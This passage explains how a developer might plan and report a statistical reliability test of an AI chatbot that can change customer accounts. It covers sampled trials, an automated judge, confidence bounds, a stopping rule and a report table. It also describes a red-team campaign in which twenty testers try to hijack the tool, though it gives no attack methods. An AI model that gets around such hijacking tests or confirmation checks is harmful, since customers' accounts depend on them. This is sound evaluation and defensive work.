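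The developer samples requests at random from recent sessions of this kind, taking at most one from each customer. The test runs on a copy of the complete system, including a confirmation step meant to catch the model's mistakes. Testing the model and the confirmation step together means the developer doesn't have to assume that they fail independently.

An automated judge compares each change with the customer's request. It first has to catch 36 out of 36 known failures, which shows a sensitivity of at least 90% with 97.5% confidence. The developer expects a failure rate of around one in 10,000 and chooses a plan that allows up to two recorded failures. With this judge, the plan takes about 8,030 trials for 97.5% confidence. Together, the two steps support the whole claim with at least 95% confidence. A chatbot as good as the developer expects would pass about 95% of the time.

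A third failure ends the test. After a fix, the new version has to pass the full plan on fresh requests, and the combined record has to support the same bound. If the third failure came on trial 1,000, about 8,740 more trials without a failure would meet both conditions.

This test doesn't cover people who try to hijack the tool, so twenty testers each spend 40 hours attacking it without sharing what they learn. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the chance that a 40-hour attack like these succeeds is still 14%. To limit the damage, the developer also lets each session change only the account of the customer who logged in, and the code that enforces this restriction needs its own check.

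The first release goes to 1% of customers, who send about 100 of these requests a day. The test therefore contains as many requests as these customers would send in the first 80 days.

### What a report of a clean result should state

A report on an adversarial test that found no failures needs several entries that Zhao's sample reliability claim doesn't include. The right-hand column shows what the developer might write if the test planned above had that result.

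| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Versions of the model, system prompt, tool code and confirmation step |
| Trial | One customer request that can reach the account tool |
| Failure | Any account change that the customer didn't ask for |
| Source of inputs | Random sample of last month's sessions, at most one per customer |
| Result | 0 recorded failures in 8,030 trials |
| Dependence | No shared templates; possible shared causes listed |
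| Judge | Caught 36 of 36 known failures; sensitivity at least 90% |
| Upper bound | 0.051%, one-sided, at 95% overall confidence |
| Expected use | 10,000 such requests a day, so up to about 5 failures a day |
| Plan and history | Two failures allowed, decided in advance; all earlier runs and fixes listed |
| Attackers | 20 separate campaigns of 40 hours, none successful; skills and access described |
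| Positive control | Share of campaigns that broke a deliberately weakened version |
| Other evidence | Code checks showing who can reach the tool and which account it can change |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, prompt, tool or login code |
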